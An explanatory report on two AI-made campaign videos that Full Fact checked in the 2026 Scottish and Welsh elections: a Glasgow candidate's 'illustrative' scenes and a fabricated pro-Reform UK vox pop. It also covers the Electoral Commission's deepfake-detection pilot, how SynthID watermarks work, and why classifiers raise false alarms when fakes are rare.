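# Full Fact's checks on AI-made campaign videos in the 2026 Scottish and Welsh elections

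## The two videos and the elections they appeared in

In the weeks before the elections of 7 May 2026 in Scotland, Wales and England, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on two cases of campaign video made with artificial intelligence. In Glasgow, a candidate for the Scottish Parliament had posted scenes of himself campaigning at events that never took place. On Facebook, a clip of street interviews showed people who do not exist saying they would vote for Reform UK. Both cases are small. The candidate finished last in his constituency, and Full Fact did not say who had made the street interviews. The cases are of interest because they bear little resemblance to the forged recordings of well-known politicians that warnings about AI in elections usually describe.

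### The Glasgow videos

Arzoo Waqqar Abdullah, an independent candidate in Glasgow Southside, shared two videos on Facebook that were made entirely with AI. They show him meeting voters, speaking at rallies and visiting a primary school and a hospital, according to Full Fact's *Glasgow candidate’s ‘illustrative’ AI campaign videos don’t show real events*.

Full Fact asked Abdullah about the posts after its monitoring software picked them up. He said the scenes were "not real events" and the videos "were always meant to be illustrative and represent my goals", meaning things he aspired to do but had not yet done.

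This explanation has some merit. Each post described its contents as an "illustrative AI scene", although low down in the caption. Politicians also often illustrate what they intend to do. An architect's drawing of a hospital that a party promises to build, for example, is an invented picture that misleads nobody.

But a drawing of a hospital shows something voters would get, while Abdullah's videos show the campaign itself, and people normally take campaign footage as a record. Viewers who see a candidate at a rally infer that a crowd came to hear him, and if they see him in a primary school, they infer that the school let him in. Nothing in the footage shows whether he did these things or would like to do them, so the explanation depends almost entirely on the caption.

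Abdullah's statement to voters appears on Democracy Club's *Arzoo Waqqar Abdullah*, a page in a public database of UK candidates. It either comes from Abdullah and his team or draws on material he had published elsewhere. It says he is "not a career politician", is "here to listen" and offers "honesty, fairness, and real accountability". The videos fit that message closely, since they show a man listening to voters in the places where public services operate. They also look like evidence that Abdullah was already doing this.

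### The street interviews

The Facebook clip is styled as a vox pop, with a presenter asking passers-by in the street how they will vote. All of them say Reform UK except one, who says Restore, presumably meaning the smaller party Restore Britain. Full Fact found Google's invisible watermark in the picture and the sound, and concluded that the footage was AI-generated and showed no real people. Nothing in the post indicated this to viewers.

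The one man who doesn't back Reform UK probably makes the clip a little easier to believe than if everyone did. But the party he chooses, Restore Britain, is not far from Reform UK. Its MP, Rupert Lowe, won his seat for Reform UK in 2024 before breaking with the party.

This AI-made vox pop doesn't show that any real person holds the view it presents. A genuine one would, though it would still be poor evidence of public opinion because an editor chooses which answers to keep.

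The clip favours Reform UK, but Full Fact did not link it to the party. It said only that it had previously checked fake AI content from the account behind the video. Praise for a party is weak evidence of who made a video, and flattering posts about politicians were common on Facebook in 2026. The Independent's *Revealed* (2026), published eleven days after the vote, described accounts that used AI to promote invented good-news stories about politicians. In one story, Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, buys a failing animal shelter and rescues 47 dogs. The maker of the street interviews may have been a supporter, someone seeking clicks, or someone else.

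The clip circulated ahead of all the votes on 7 May. It appears to be set in London, since it shows a number 73 bus with its destination given simply as "London". Londoners were electing borough councils that day, not a parliament. Although the clip wasn't particularly Scottish or Welsh, it belongs to those campaigns because Facebook users in Scotland and Wales, like those in England, could come across it shortly before they voted.

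Full Fact published both checks during the campaign, the Glasgow one first. Its politics page, which runs from newest to oldest, lists eight other items between them. The check on the street interviews came out in late April or the first days of May. The exact publication dates of both checks are uncertain.

### The elections of 7 May 2026

Scotland and Wales elected their parliaments on the same day that much of England voted for local councils. The Scottish Parliament is often called Holyrood, after its site in Edinburgh, and the Welsh parliament is called the Senedd.

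Each voter in Scotland has two votes, one for a constituency and one for a larger region (Scottish Parliament, 2026). A constituency candidate such as Abdullah competes for a local area's single seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes. Constituencies elect 73 of the 129 members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs). The other 56 represent the regions, and their seats are shared out in a way that brings each party's total closer to its share of the vote. This is the Additional Member System, a form of proportional representation.

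*Election 2026*, a briefing for the Scottish Parliament by Aiton, Feeney-Seale and colleagues (2026), reports that Reform UK won 15.8% of the constituency vote but no constituencies. The party won 17 regional seats, up from none in 2021, and tied with Labour as the second-largest party, behind the Scottish National Party (SNP) on 58. In Wales, the successful party was Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

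A clip of voters backing Reform UK was plausible, but it exaggerated the party's support. The party won 16.6% of the regional vote in Scotland, or about one vote in six, while nearly everyone in the AI-made street scene supports it.

Glasgow Southside was a more prominent contest than Abdullah's part in it might suggest. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's former First Minister, had held the seat for the SNP and stood down before the election. Gilmour (2026), in *The Greens win big in Nicola Sturgeon’s former seat*, reported that Holly Bruce of the Scottish Greens won it with 36.5% of the vote, beating a serving SNP minister, Kaukab Stewart. It was one of the first two constituencies the Greens had ever won. The full count appears in the Scottish Parliament's *2026 Election Results* (2026):

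| Candidate | Party | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Holly Bruce | Scottish Green Party | 14,048 |
| Kaukab Stewart | Scottish National Party | 10,947 |
| Rashid Hussain | Scottish Labour Party | 7,300 |
| Gordon Millar | Reform UK | 3,019 |
| Ross Hutton | Scottish Conservative & Unionist Party | 1,383 |
| Rachel Park | Scottish Liberal Democrats | 1,143 |
| Muhammad Kamran Butt | Scottish Common Party | 512 |
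| Arzoo Waqqar Abdullah | Independent | 147 |

Abdullah received 147 of the 38,499 votes cast for the eight candidates, or about 0.4%. Bruce beat Stewart by 3,101 votes, about 21 times Abdullah's total.

AI video was also a minor part of what fact-checkers dealt with that spring. A week before polling, Carman, a co-investigator on the Scottish Election Study, warned in *Fake News, Real Concern* (2026) of AI-generated fake news, doctored videos and social media posts amplified from abroad, and asked whether Scottish voters were ready for them. Some of this material did appear. But in *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026), Full Fact's editor, Steve Nowottny, wrote that the charity's biggest investigation of the campaign was into misleading bar charts in local election leaflets, a problem it had been writing about for well over a decade. It found more than a dozen leaflets with misleading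 or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote. These leaflets created a false impression similar to the one in the street interviews, without needing AI.

### Full Fact and the Electoral Commission

Two organisations appear in both cases, one of which is Full Fact. Its annual report (Full Fact, 2026) describes a team of fact-checkers, technologists, researchers and policy specialists who check claims of public interest, ask people to correct the record, build AI tools that help small teams monitor large amounts of material, and campaign for changes in the system. The charity can ask a candidate to change a post but cannot force a change.

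Full Fact wants the Representation of the People Bill, election legislation before the UK Parliament, to include stronger rules on political deepfakes, and it argued for them in its article on Abdullah. It is therefore campaigning for regulation while also being the main source on both sets of videos. This gives little reason to doubt its central findings, because Abdullah confirmed that his scenes were not real, and the finding about the street interviews rests on a watermark as well as visible errors in the footage. It is a better reason to be cautious about how much weight Full Fact gives the two cases as a danger to democracy.

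The Electoral Commission independently regulates election campaigns and campaign finance in the UK. From April to June 2026, it ran a trial of software that searches social media for political deepfakes in England, Scotland and Wales. The Commission said that a human analyst would review every suspected deepfake before it took any action, and that it would not remove content itself but might ask a platform to do so in serious cases.

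### What counts as a deepfake

News coverage often calls all such material "deepfakes". Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), for instance, describes "political deepfakes" as digitally created or altered content, often false images, videos and audio recordings. Both cases fit this broad definition, and arguably so does a retouched photograph of a real event. Just before polling day, for example, the SNP edited a picture of its leader, John Swinney, to make a billboard behind him clearer. The edit left distortions, and some social media users then doubted the picture, although the event it showed had really happened.

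An AI-generated video is footage produced wholly by a generative model. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, video or imagery that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A video can be one without being the other, because the first term depends on how the video was made and the second on whether it misrepresents a real person.

The street interviews are AI-generated video but not deepfakes, because they contain no real person to misrepresent. In the same period, Full Fact checked a deepfake built on genuine footage, in which someone had added fake audio to an old recording of Donald Trump so that he seemed to criticise the Mayor of London. Abdullah's videos are harder to classify. They fit the literal definition of a deepfake, because they show a real person appearing to visit a school he did not visit. But he published them himself, about himself, and hardly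 anyone who worries about deepfakes has that in mind.

People usually think of political deepfakes as fakes of a politician made by someone else. In 2025 a deepfake in Ireland falsely showed a presidential candidate withdrawing from the race, an example the Electoral Commission cited when it described its trial. Scotland had a milder, satirical case around the 2024 general election. Holyrood's *Truth be told* described a clip by a Glasgow-born social media user living in the United States, in which Swinney appears to suggest that the SNP plans "to do whatever we want" after the vote.

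In its review, Full Fact said the AI cases of 2026 "weren't all the same kind of problem". It separated fabricated imagery passed off as real from illustrative use, where the issue is how prominent the label should be, and from small edits that make people doubt genuine pictures. These categories are based on how the material is used, but when deciding what to do about a particular video, it is more helpful to ask who appears in it, because that largely determines who can expose the falsehood and who is harmed by it.

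A deepfake of a real opponent harms an identifiable person's reputation or vote, as well as the voters who believe it. The Irish candidate could deny withdrawing, had every reason to do so quickly, and could complain to the platform and the authorities.

A candidate who publishes an invented record of himself knows what is true, and he can change the post the same day. Journalists can also contact him about it. The video doesn't twist anyone's words, but it may disadvantage voters who mistake the scenes for real footage and rival candidates who actually spent time at schools. The open question is whether viewers understood what they were watching.

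A video of invented members of the public misleads viewers about public opinion by suggesting that ordinary people are moving towards a party. No real person can come forward to deny being in it, and there is no original interview to compare with the fake. The party that benefits may know nothing about the video.

Some videos and images fit more than one of these descriptions. The voters and crowds around Abdullah are presumably as synthetic as the people in the Facebook clip, so his videos also show an invented public. Another kind of mixed case appeared in April, when someone altered a photograph of the Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin out campaigning. She posted the original on 12 April, and within hours a version with different people beside her was circulating. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) reported that the supporters in the original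 appeared to be white, and that the edited picture showed Asian supporters in their place. Pochin and the campaign outing were real, and the edited picture could be compared with her original photograph. No original was available for the street interviews.

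## Finding AI-made videos among millions of posts

During the campaign, Full Fact and the Electoral Commission both used software to look for misleading material. Full Fact followed candidates' accounts, while the Commission's pilot scanned about three million social media posts for deepfakes. Full Fact reported on the Glasgow videos and the street interviews. The Commission said its pilot did not cover the Glasgow videos, and it probably did not cover the street interviews either.

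### How Full Fact monitored candidates

Full Fact began with a list of candidates' social media accounts, which Democracy Club compiles from public submissions. A small program, which Full Fact published as *election-2026-candidate-analysis*, converts this data into a format that the charity's AI tools can read. The program leaves out accounts on Mastodon, a smaller social network.

Full Fact (2026) planned to follow the listed accounts on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, and ended up monitoring over a thousand candidates in England, Scotland and Wales. That was roughly one in 25 of the more than 25,000 people who stood on 7 May, according to the Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026). Coverage of Scotland and Wales was probably much better, because those two elections had only 1,360 candidates between them and Full Fact had assigned staff specifically to each for the first time.

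After collecting the posts, the tools search the text for claims that a fact-checker could test. They also alert staff when a candidate repeats something Full Fact has already found to be false. This works well for statements in words. For example, it found a Plaid Cymru candidate's incorrect figure for youth unemployment, which the party deleted after Full Fact published its check.

It is less suited to invented footage, because a video of a man shaking hands outside a school makes no claim in words, even if the visit never happened. Full Fact therefore added a check of the pictures themselves. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in April, it said it was checking images shared by candidates for SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to find AI-generated content. By then such content was a much larger part of its work, with the number of published fact checks involving suspected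 AI content rising from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025.

Full Fact said the tools that spotted Abdullah's videos had also identified a SynthID watermark in them. It did not say what first drew attention to the posts. It could have been the watermark, or a text search could have picked up the words "illustrative AI scene" in the captions.

People make the final selection. Full Fact said it would concentrate on the most prominent, harmful or newsworthy claims, and it wrote just over 15 fact checks on the elections in about five weeks. Fact-checkers have to pass over most of what the charity's tools analyse. During the 2024 general election campaign, the tools analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, and staff reached about 217 verdicts, roughly one for every 660 items. Abdullah was not a prominent candidate, so Full Fact presumably chose his videos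 because a candidate inventing his own campaign was new.

Searching from a list of candidates misses material that other people post, so Full Fact relied partly on its readers, who could send it examples through a WhatsApp tip line. Several sent in claims by Reform UK about council tax, which Full Fact used in an analysis of what the party had and hadn't promised. Full Fact also collected leaflets with Democracy Club and examined online political adverts with Who Targets Me, a group that tracks them.

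The tip line also partly makes up for a long-standing limit on outside software, which cannot read WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted. In 2024 Full Fact's Wilkinson told Crowther, in *AI tool to help fact-check election claims*, that this would remain a challenge, but that misinformation "does tend to leak between channels". Readers can forward these messages to the tip line, but they mostly report things they already doubt, so it is likely to work worst for the most convincing fakes.

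Full Fact did not say how it found the street interviews. It had checked AI content from the same Facebook account before, so it may have been monitoring that account. Or a reader may have sent in the clip. Monitoring candidates would have led Full Fact to the clip only if a candidate had shared it.

### What the collection of posts leaves out

Full Fact's *What the Scottish and Welsh election candidates talked about on social media* gives some idea of what this monitoring gathered. The charity collected 33,294 posts, about 1,660 a day, that candidates in the two countries had published on Facebook and X from 15 April to 4 May. It then used a generative AI model to sort by topic the 19,126 posts that came from the six main parties in each nation.

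The posts were collected to find out what candidates were talking about, and Full Fact did not count how many contained AI-made pictures or video. The collection still shows what a fairly thorough attempt to follow candidates can miss.

Democracy Club listed 685 candidates for the Scottish Parliament and 675 for the Senedd, but not all of them had accounts on Facebook or X, and some shared an account run by their local party. Full Fact could not be sure it had captured every post from those who had accounts. The analysis excluded YouTube and TikTok, where video is the main format, as well as polling day and the two days before it.

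The largest omission was of minor parties and independents, who ran about 17% of the accounts but wrote 43% of the posts. Full Fact left them out of the main analysis because some of them posted about a small number of specific issues. This makes sense in a study of what the parties were discussing, but Abdullah was an independent, so any of his posts in the collection would have been among the 14,168 that Full Fact set aside.

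The model also used only a post's text, even when the post included a picture or video, so it could not classify posts without words. Two fact-checkers reviewed a random sample of its decisions and found them reliable, but they were checking the topics, not whether the pictures were real.

The model assigned no topic to about half of the posts. Many of these described campaign activity, such as knocking on doors or going to political events. Abdullah's videos imitate this kind of post, which is so common that one more would hardly stand out. Such posts also contain very little for software that looks for claims to examine.

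### The Electoral Commission's pilot

The Electoral Commission searched for deepfakes directly, rather than starting from a list of candidates' claims. It worked with the Accelerated Capability Environment, an innovation unit within the Home Office. The Commission said the system searched for audio and video deepfakes "intended to mislead voters about the electoral process or falsely depict candidates". Its examples were a false video of a candidate withdrawing and a false audio clip of a candidate making offensive remarks. The pilot did not include Northern Ireland, which had no elections that day.

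The Commission's model case is the Irish deepfake of 2025, in which the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw days before the vote. She also seemed to say that the election had been cancelled and to urge her supporters not to vote, according to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. The video fits both parts of the pilot's scope, since it misrepresented a candidate and misled people about whether there would be a vote. It also suits a regulator that does not want to judge arguments between parties, because whether an election is going ahead is a matter of fact that the authorities can confirm at once.

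Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, told a panel at the Conservative Party conference in October that a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". The Irish case is weak support for this. Connolly won, and although she might have won by more without the deepfake, nothing in the result suggests that it moved many votes.

Before the human review, software gives each item a confidence score, as Rangarajan explained to Eichler (2026) in *Fighting the Fakes*. Any such score needs a threshold above which an analyst looks at the item. Lowering the threshold catches more deepfakes but gives analysts more harmless posts to check. Analysts review the items because detection tools make mistakes. Sarah Mackie, who leads the Commission's work in Scotland, acknowledged before the pilot that the software could not always provide complete certainty, according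 to *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*.

The Commission wants to warn the affected candidate or party within three hours of a deepfake's first appearance. Rangarajan chose that limit because a post takes about three hours to go viral. He described the approach as "perpetrator neutral". The Commission concentrates on telling the people a deepfake affects, because tracing its maker can take weeks or months, and by then the election is usually over.

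This target is demanding because the three hours start when someone posts the deepfake, not when the software finds it. In that time the system has to collect and score the post, and then an analyst has to review it and contact the candidate. Meeting the target for a video posted late at night would require analysts on duty overnight. In the remarks that Ball reported, Rangarajan gave no figure for how often the pilot had met the target.

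Access to posts is another difficulty. As Full Fact pointed out in its evidence to Parliament, the Commission can compel a platform to hand over information only if it opens a formal investigation. It therefore can't use this power for routine monitoring during a campaign. Rangarajan doubted that the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and said others could probably do it better.

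### What the pilot's figures mean

Rangarajan told the panel that the pilot's software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Analysts judged ten of these to be "really quite misleading", and the Commission referred them to social media companies or the police. He said the ten posts had not had a very large effect.

The software flagged about one post in every 20,400. The analysts upheld 6.8% of those flags, or one for every 300,000 posts.

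Even if all of the other 137 flags were mistakes, the software would have wrongly flagged only about one post in 21,900. The 6.8% rate is low because AI-made videos were so rare among the posts that even a small error rate would produce more false alarms than real finds.

The 137 were also probably not all mistakes. Rangarajan said that ten items were seriously misleading, but some of the others may have been deepfakes that were obvious jokes or showed people who were not candidates. The 6.8% therefore depends on both how well the software recognises deepfakes and how many deepfakes the analysts considered serious, and the published figures give no way to separate the two.

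The analysts' workload seems to have been light. If all 147 flags had come between the start of April and polling day, the analysts would have received about four a day. At that rate, the Commission could have lowered the threshold and sent them several times as many posts, which would probably have been worth doing in a trial meant to test how well the system works.

The most important number, how many serious deepfakes the software failed to flag, is missing. Nobody can work it out from the three figures Rangarajan gave, because they cover only the posts the software flagged. Analysts reviewed 147 posts, and nearly three million went unread. The table sets out four possibilities that would all have produced the same published results.

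| Serious deepfakes missed | Total among the three million posts | Share that the pilot found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

People could check a random sample of the unflagged posts to choose between these rows, but deepfakes are so rare that this could take a great deal of work. If the software had missed ten, analysts would have to read about 780,000 randomly chosen posts, roughly a quarter of the total, for a 95% chance of finding even one. A smaller sample could still rule out the worst case. If the software had missed 990, for instance, a sample of about 9,000 posts would probably contain at least one.

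An easier test would be to add known deepfakes to the stream of posts and count how many the software flags. If it caught 45 out of 50, that would be good evidence that it finds most deepfakes of the kind used in the test, but weaker evidence that it finds those made with newer tools. Rangarajan mentioned neither kind of test in the remarks Ball reported.

Even if the system classified all three million posts correctly, it would miss deepfakes in anything it had not collected, including private messages. Rangarajan did not tell the panel which platforms the posts came from or how the Commission had selected them. If the selection favoured posts that mentioned candidates by name, for example, the share of deepfakes among them could be quite different from the share on social media as a whole.

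Surveys suggest that deepfakes were more familiar to voters than one post in 300,000 might imply. *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign* (Betteley, 2026) reports that 12% of people in Wales told the Commission they had seen deepfake material before the Senedd election. The figure for England was around one in ten. Yet the Commission's report on the English elections also said the pilot had found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread, according to *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026).

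Both findings can be true, because the pilot counted posts and a single post can reach a very large number of people. Respondents may also have been thinking of a deepfake of a foreign politician or an AI-made video like the street interviews, or have been wrong about what was fake. But the pilot might have missed a good deal, and its figures give no reason to dismiss that explanation.

In the Electoral Commission's *Post count statement* (2026), Cahir Hughes, the Commission's acting head in Scotland, said that it had been alert to AI-generated content but had "not seen significant deepfakes affecting the Scottish Parliament election". This is consistent with the ten serious cases, since the pilot covered three countries and Rangarajan did not say where those cases came from. It is also decent evidence against anything on the scale of the Connolly video, because journalists, parties and the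 candidate would have noticed a famous Scottish politician apparently pulling out of the race, even if the software had missed it. It is much weaker evidence against small or local deepfakes, which could easily have passed unnoticed.

### Whether the two cases fell within the pilot

Full Fact sent Abdullah's original posts to the Commission, which said they would have fallen outside the pilot because each video carried the label "illustrative AI scene". The label came at the end of the caption, but it was the only reason the Commission gave. It did not argue that the videos were harmless or that they were exempt because the candidate had made them himself.

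Without the label, the videos would arguably have been within the pilot's scope, since they show a candidate doing things he did not do. If someone had downloaded one and posted it again with a different caption, the same footage could have come within scope. An analyst would need to see the whole post, not just the video, to know whether the pilot covered it.

Neither Full Fact nor the Commission has said whether the street interviews fell within the pilot, so this can only be inferred from the pilot's published scope. The clip carried no label, so it would not be excluded for the same reason as Abdullah's videos. But it shows only an invented presenter and invented voters, so it doesn't falsely depict a candidate. Full Fact described nothing in it about when or how to vote, or about who was standing.

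The clip was probably outside the pilot, because the Commission's own account suggests a narrow meaning of "the electoral process". Both of its examples involve candidates, and Rangarajan told the panel that it focuses on falsehoods that could undermine the running of the election itself. A false impression of Reform UK's popularity doesn't do that. The best argument for including the clip is that the phrase could be read more broadly, since some voters, especially tactical ones, consider how other people intend to vote, and the clip misleads them about it.

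The software may still have flagged the clip, because a tool can look for signs of synthetic video without checking whether the people on screen are candidates. The clip could even be one of the 137 items that the analysts did not uphold. If they had wanted to act on it, the three-hour warning would have been of little use, because the system is designed to alert a candidate or party harmed by a deepfake, and the clip mentioned only the parties it made look popular.

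## Establishing that a video was made with AI

Evidence that AI made or altered a video does not show whether the events in it happened. The SNP altered its photograph of John Swinney, but the event it showed was real. Abdullah's videos came entirely from AI, but only his own admission established that he had never visited the primary school, since a candidate could use AI to recreate a real visit.

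It makes sense to check for the watermark first, because this takes a minute and a positive result is hard to explain any other way. The next steps are to look for an original version or someone else's pictures of the same event, and then to examine the footage closely for errors. Software that judges a video only by its appearance is best used late, because it makes more mistakes. Fact-checkers can contact whoever posted the video at any stage.

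| Check | What a positive result shows | What remains possible if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermark | A participating company's AI tools made or edited at least part of the file | Another company's tool made it, or the watermark is too damaged to read |
| Search for an original or other pictures | What someone changed, or that the event took place | The video is entirely synthetic, or nobody else recorded the event |
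| Visual errors | Probable generation or editing | A better model, or a more careful maker |
| Detection software without a watermark | A probability, which depends on how common fakes are | The software missed it |
| Reply from the person who posted it | An admission is strong evidence | A denial is weak evidence if the person has a reason to lie |

### How SynthID works

Google announced SynthID in 2023 and uses it on both pictures and video. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images. When a Google tool generates a picture, a separate neural network called the encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels before the user receives the file. Another network, the decoder, can later look for the pattern these changes leave. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, which would discard any information stored alongside the picture.

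Google's engineers trained the encoder, which adds the mark to a picture, together with the decoder, which detects it. Training adjusts both so that the decoder correctly classes pictures as marked or unmarked as often as possible, even after random edits such as cropping or compression. It must also keep the visible difference between the original and the marked picture below a fixed limit. A stronger mark would survive heavier editing, but people might notice it. To test whether the mark was visible, members of the team looked at both versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted their success rate to be close to chance.

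The decoder gives each file a score. The engineers set the threshold for a detection by running the decoder on files with no watermark and choosing a score that very few of those files exceed. As with the pilot's confidence scores, a lower threshold would find more watermarks but cause more false alarms.

Gowal and colleagues set the threshold in their main test to give one false alarm for every 1,000 unmarked pictures. SynthID's decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks after edits of random strength and 99.72% after edits at their most severe. The next best system found 83.37% after the severe edits. SynthID did worst after a severe combination of several edits, when its decoder found 98.06%.

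These are very good results, but they come from Google's own test of a version it supplies to partners, on 10,000 still photographs. They don't show how often a watermark survives when someone downloads a video, trims it, adds captions and posts it again. It did survive in both election cases, since Full Fact detected it in videos that people had shared on Facebook.

The system can also return no verdict. Gowal and colleagues describe comparing a file's score with those of known marked and unmarked examples, and abstaining when the comparison is not clear enough. Users of Google's Gemini app may also see an unclear result. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives two common reasons: the picture has too little detail to hold a watermark, or the edit was probably too small.

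### What a positive result shows

A detected watermark does not show whether AI made the whole file or only edited it (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). For a video, Gemini lists the parts where it found the watermark, but Google warns that the mark may not be present throughout each part.

Full Fact found SynthID in both the picture and the sound of the street interviews. If only the sound had carried it, the footage might have been a genuine recording with false voices added, like the old Trump footage with new audio. Even with the watermark in both, someone could still have used Google's tools to edit real interviews. The errors in the background make that unlikely, because they affect the street as well as the people talking.

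### Whose tools add the watermark

By late 2026, companies other than Google were also using SynthID. On 7 October Google opened its SynthID Detector, a website for checking files, to anyone with an account. Previously, only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use it. The site covers media made with AI from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as coming soon. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as a partner.

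A company on Google's list does not necessarily mark everything its tools produce. According to InfoQ (2026), Nvidia planned to use SynthID in its Cosmos models, which are only part of its range. OpenAI has its own checking page, which supports images, audio and PDFs but not video. Meta, Midjourney and xAI, the maker of Grok, are not on the list.

SynthID's spread beyond Google has already helped fact-checkers. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) reported a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools in an edited photograph of the home secretary. Such a check would have been much less reliable during the May elections.

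### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

Google's guidance on what a missing watermark means is inconsistent. Its help page says that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the file, but also that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The Detector's own guidance is more careful and says that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The file may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID or didn't yet use it when the file was made, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal.

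A watermark check can miss most AI-made pictures. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports a test of 200 pictures that people posted on X during the election campaign, between 21 and 28 April, as the work of OpenAI's new image model. OpenAI's checker found the SynthID watermark in only 36 of them and missed the other 164. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had the watermark, compared with 36 of the 55 posted from that day on, so OpenAI had evidently begun adding it around then.

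Ali also looked for Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and editing that some AI tools attach. There were none, because X removes this information when a user uploads a picture. Most files that fact-checkers receive have already been through a social network, so these records are of limited use to them.

People can also remove watermarks deliberately. EBU Spotlight, a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, notes that internet users have built tools they claim can do this. Watermarks are therefore most likely to be missing from videos meant to deceive voters, since a candidate like Abdullah, who described his scenes as AI in the captions, has no reason to remove them.

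Full Fact's tools looked for SynthID watermarks in candidates' posts, and in April 2026 these appeared mostly in content from Google's tools. Similar videos made with another company's model would have been harder to find, so the watermarked cases from the campaign are poor evidence of which tools people were using.

New laws may make it easier to establish that a video was made with AI. California and the European Union introduced rules on 2 August that require many AI companies to offer a public detector, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that month. Seven appeared to have no such detector, and only one of the others had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own tool.

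*Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Google made its visible watermark optional in August. Viewers can therefore no longer rely on this simpler clue. The invisible watermark remains, but people are unlikely to check for it unless they already suspect a video.

### Visual clues in the two videos

In the Glasgow videos, Full Fact noticed background buses that blended into each other and shops with gibberish signs. Some shops had invented names or looked nothing like the real ones. The street interviews showed strange writing on a bus stop, a 73 bus with "London" as its destination, and a shop called "Local Shop".

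Some of these are errors in drawing. A video model produces pictures that resemble its training footage, without keeping a separate record of how many buses are in the street or how to spell the name above a shop. Two passing buses can merge, and lettering can turn into shapes that only look like letters. Anyone who pauses the video can see these errors, but most people watch it playing on a small screen and won't study the background.

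The bus and the shop name show a different kind of error, text that is legible but doesn't make sense. "London" is no use as a destination to passengers already in London. "Local Shop" is weaker evidence, since real shops can have dull names, but it reads more like a description than a name. Shops that don't match their real counterparts are better evidence, because someone who knows the street can check them.

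Visual errors become less useful as evidence as models improve, because better models make fewer of them. Someone making a video can also generate several versions and post the one with the fewest errors. People who have been told to look for garbled signs may also be more likely than others to trust a fake that has none.

Factual mistakes about the world may persist longer than visual flaws as AI models improve. A better model can draw a sharp shop sign and still put the wrong shop on a particular Glasgow street. It would need accurate pictures of that street, from its training or from the person using it, to get this right. But a video's maker can avoid the problem by setting the scene in a plain room or on a street that nobody could identify.

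Visual clues were still present in the summer. Full Fact's *Image of Andy Burnham running has been edited to include film crew* describes disembodied feet, merging cars and a microphone coming out of a hedge. Such examples probably make fakes look clumsier than they are, because fakes with obvious errors are easier for fact-checkers to notice and debunk.

### False alarms when AI-made videos are rare

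Many detection tools do not need a watermark. They are classifiers, which are software trained on examples to distinguish AI-made material from genuine recordings. They can catch output from companies that do not use SynthID, but Google DeepMind (2024) warned that they often work well only on particular tasks and become less reliable across different kinds of content.

Most of the videos that a fairly accurate classifier flags can be genuine when it searches a large collection containing few AI-made videos. In an invented example, a classifier searches 30,000 campaign videos, 300 of which were made with AI. It catches 90% of the AI-made videos and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, so it flags 270 AI-made videos and 297 of the 29,700 genuine ones. Fewer than half of its 567 flags are correct.

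The table keeps everything else in this example the same and changes only the rate of false alarms.

| Genuine videos wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270 | 297 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 270 | 30 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 270 | 3 | 99% |

Before the test, the odds that a given video is AI-made are 1 to 99. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos, it is 90 times as likely to flag an AI-made video as a genuine one, so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 99, just under even. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000, it is 9,000 times as likely to flag an AI-made video as a genuine one, and a flag raises the odds to 9,000 to 99.

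The same classifier is far more useful on videos people already have good reason to doubt. If AI made 50 out of 100 such videos, the classifier would correctly flag 45 of them and wrongly flag an average of 0.5 of the other 50. A fact-checker with one suspicious clip can therefore learn a lot from a tool that would be useless for scanning a whole election. The Electoral Commission's pilot also faced this problem.

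Real classifiers often do worse than the invented one. Ali tested four on 200 AI-made pictures and 200 photographs from before 2015. The best, from the company Hive, caught 84% of the AI-made pictures and flagged none of the photographs. Another caught about the same share but wrongly flagged 19% of the photographs.

Combining tools helps. Ali tried the four classifiers together with OpenAI's SynthID check. When a flag from any one of the five was enough, they caught 98% of the AI-made pictures but also flagged 28% of the genuine ones. When at least two had to flag a picture, they still caught 91.5% of the AI-made ones and wrongly flagged only 2% of the genuine ones. That works well for checking a single picture, but in the invented collection of 30,000 videos, the same rates would produce about 594 false flags and only 275 correct ones.

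The watermark check has a much better record, but it could still raise many false alarms. OpenAI's checker found SynthID in none of Ali's 200 genuine photographs. That sample is too small to show that the false-alarm rate is close to zero, and Ali calculates that it could be as high as 1.83%. At that rate, the check would wrongly flag about 540 videos in the invented collection. The true rate is probably far lower, since Google describes false detections as very rare, but Google has not published a figure for the public site.

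### AI edits and real events

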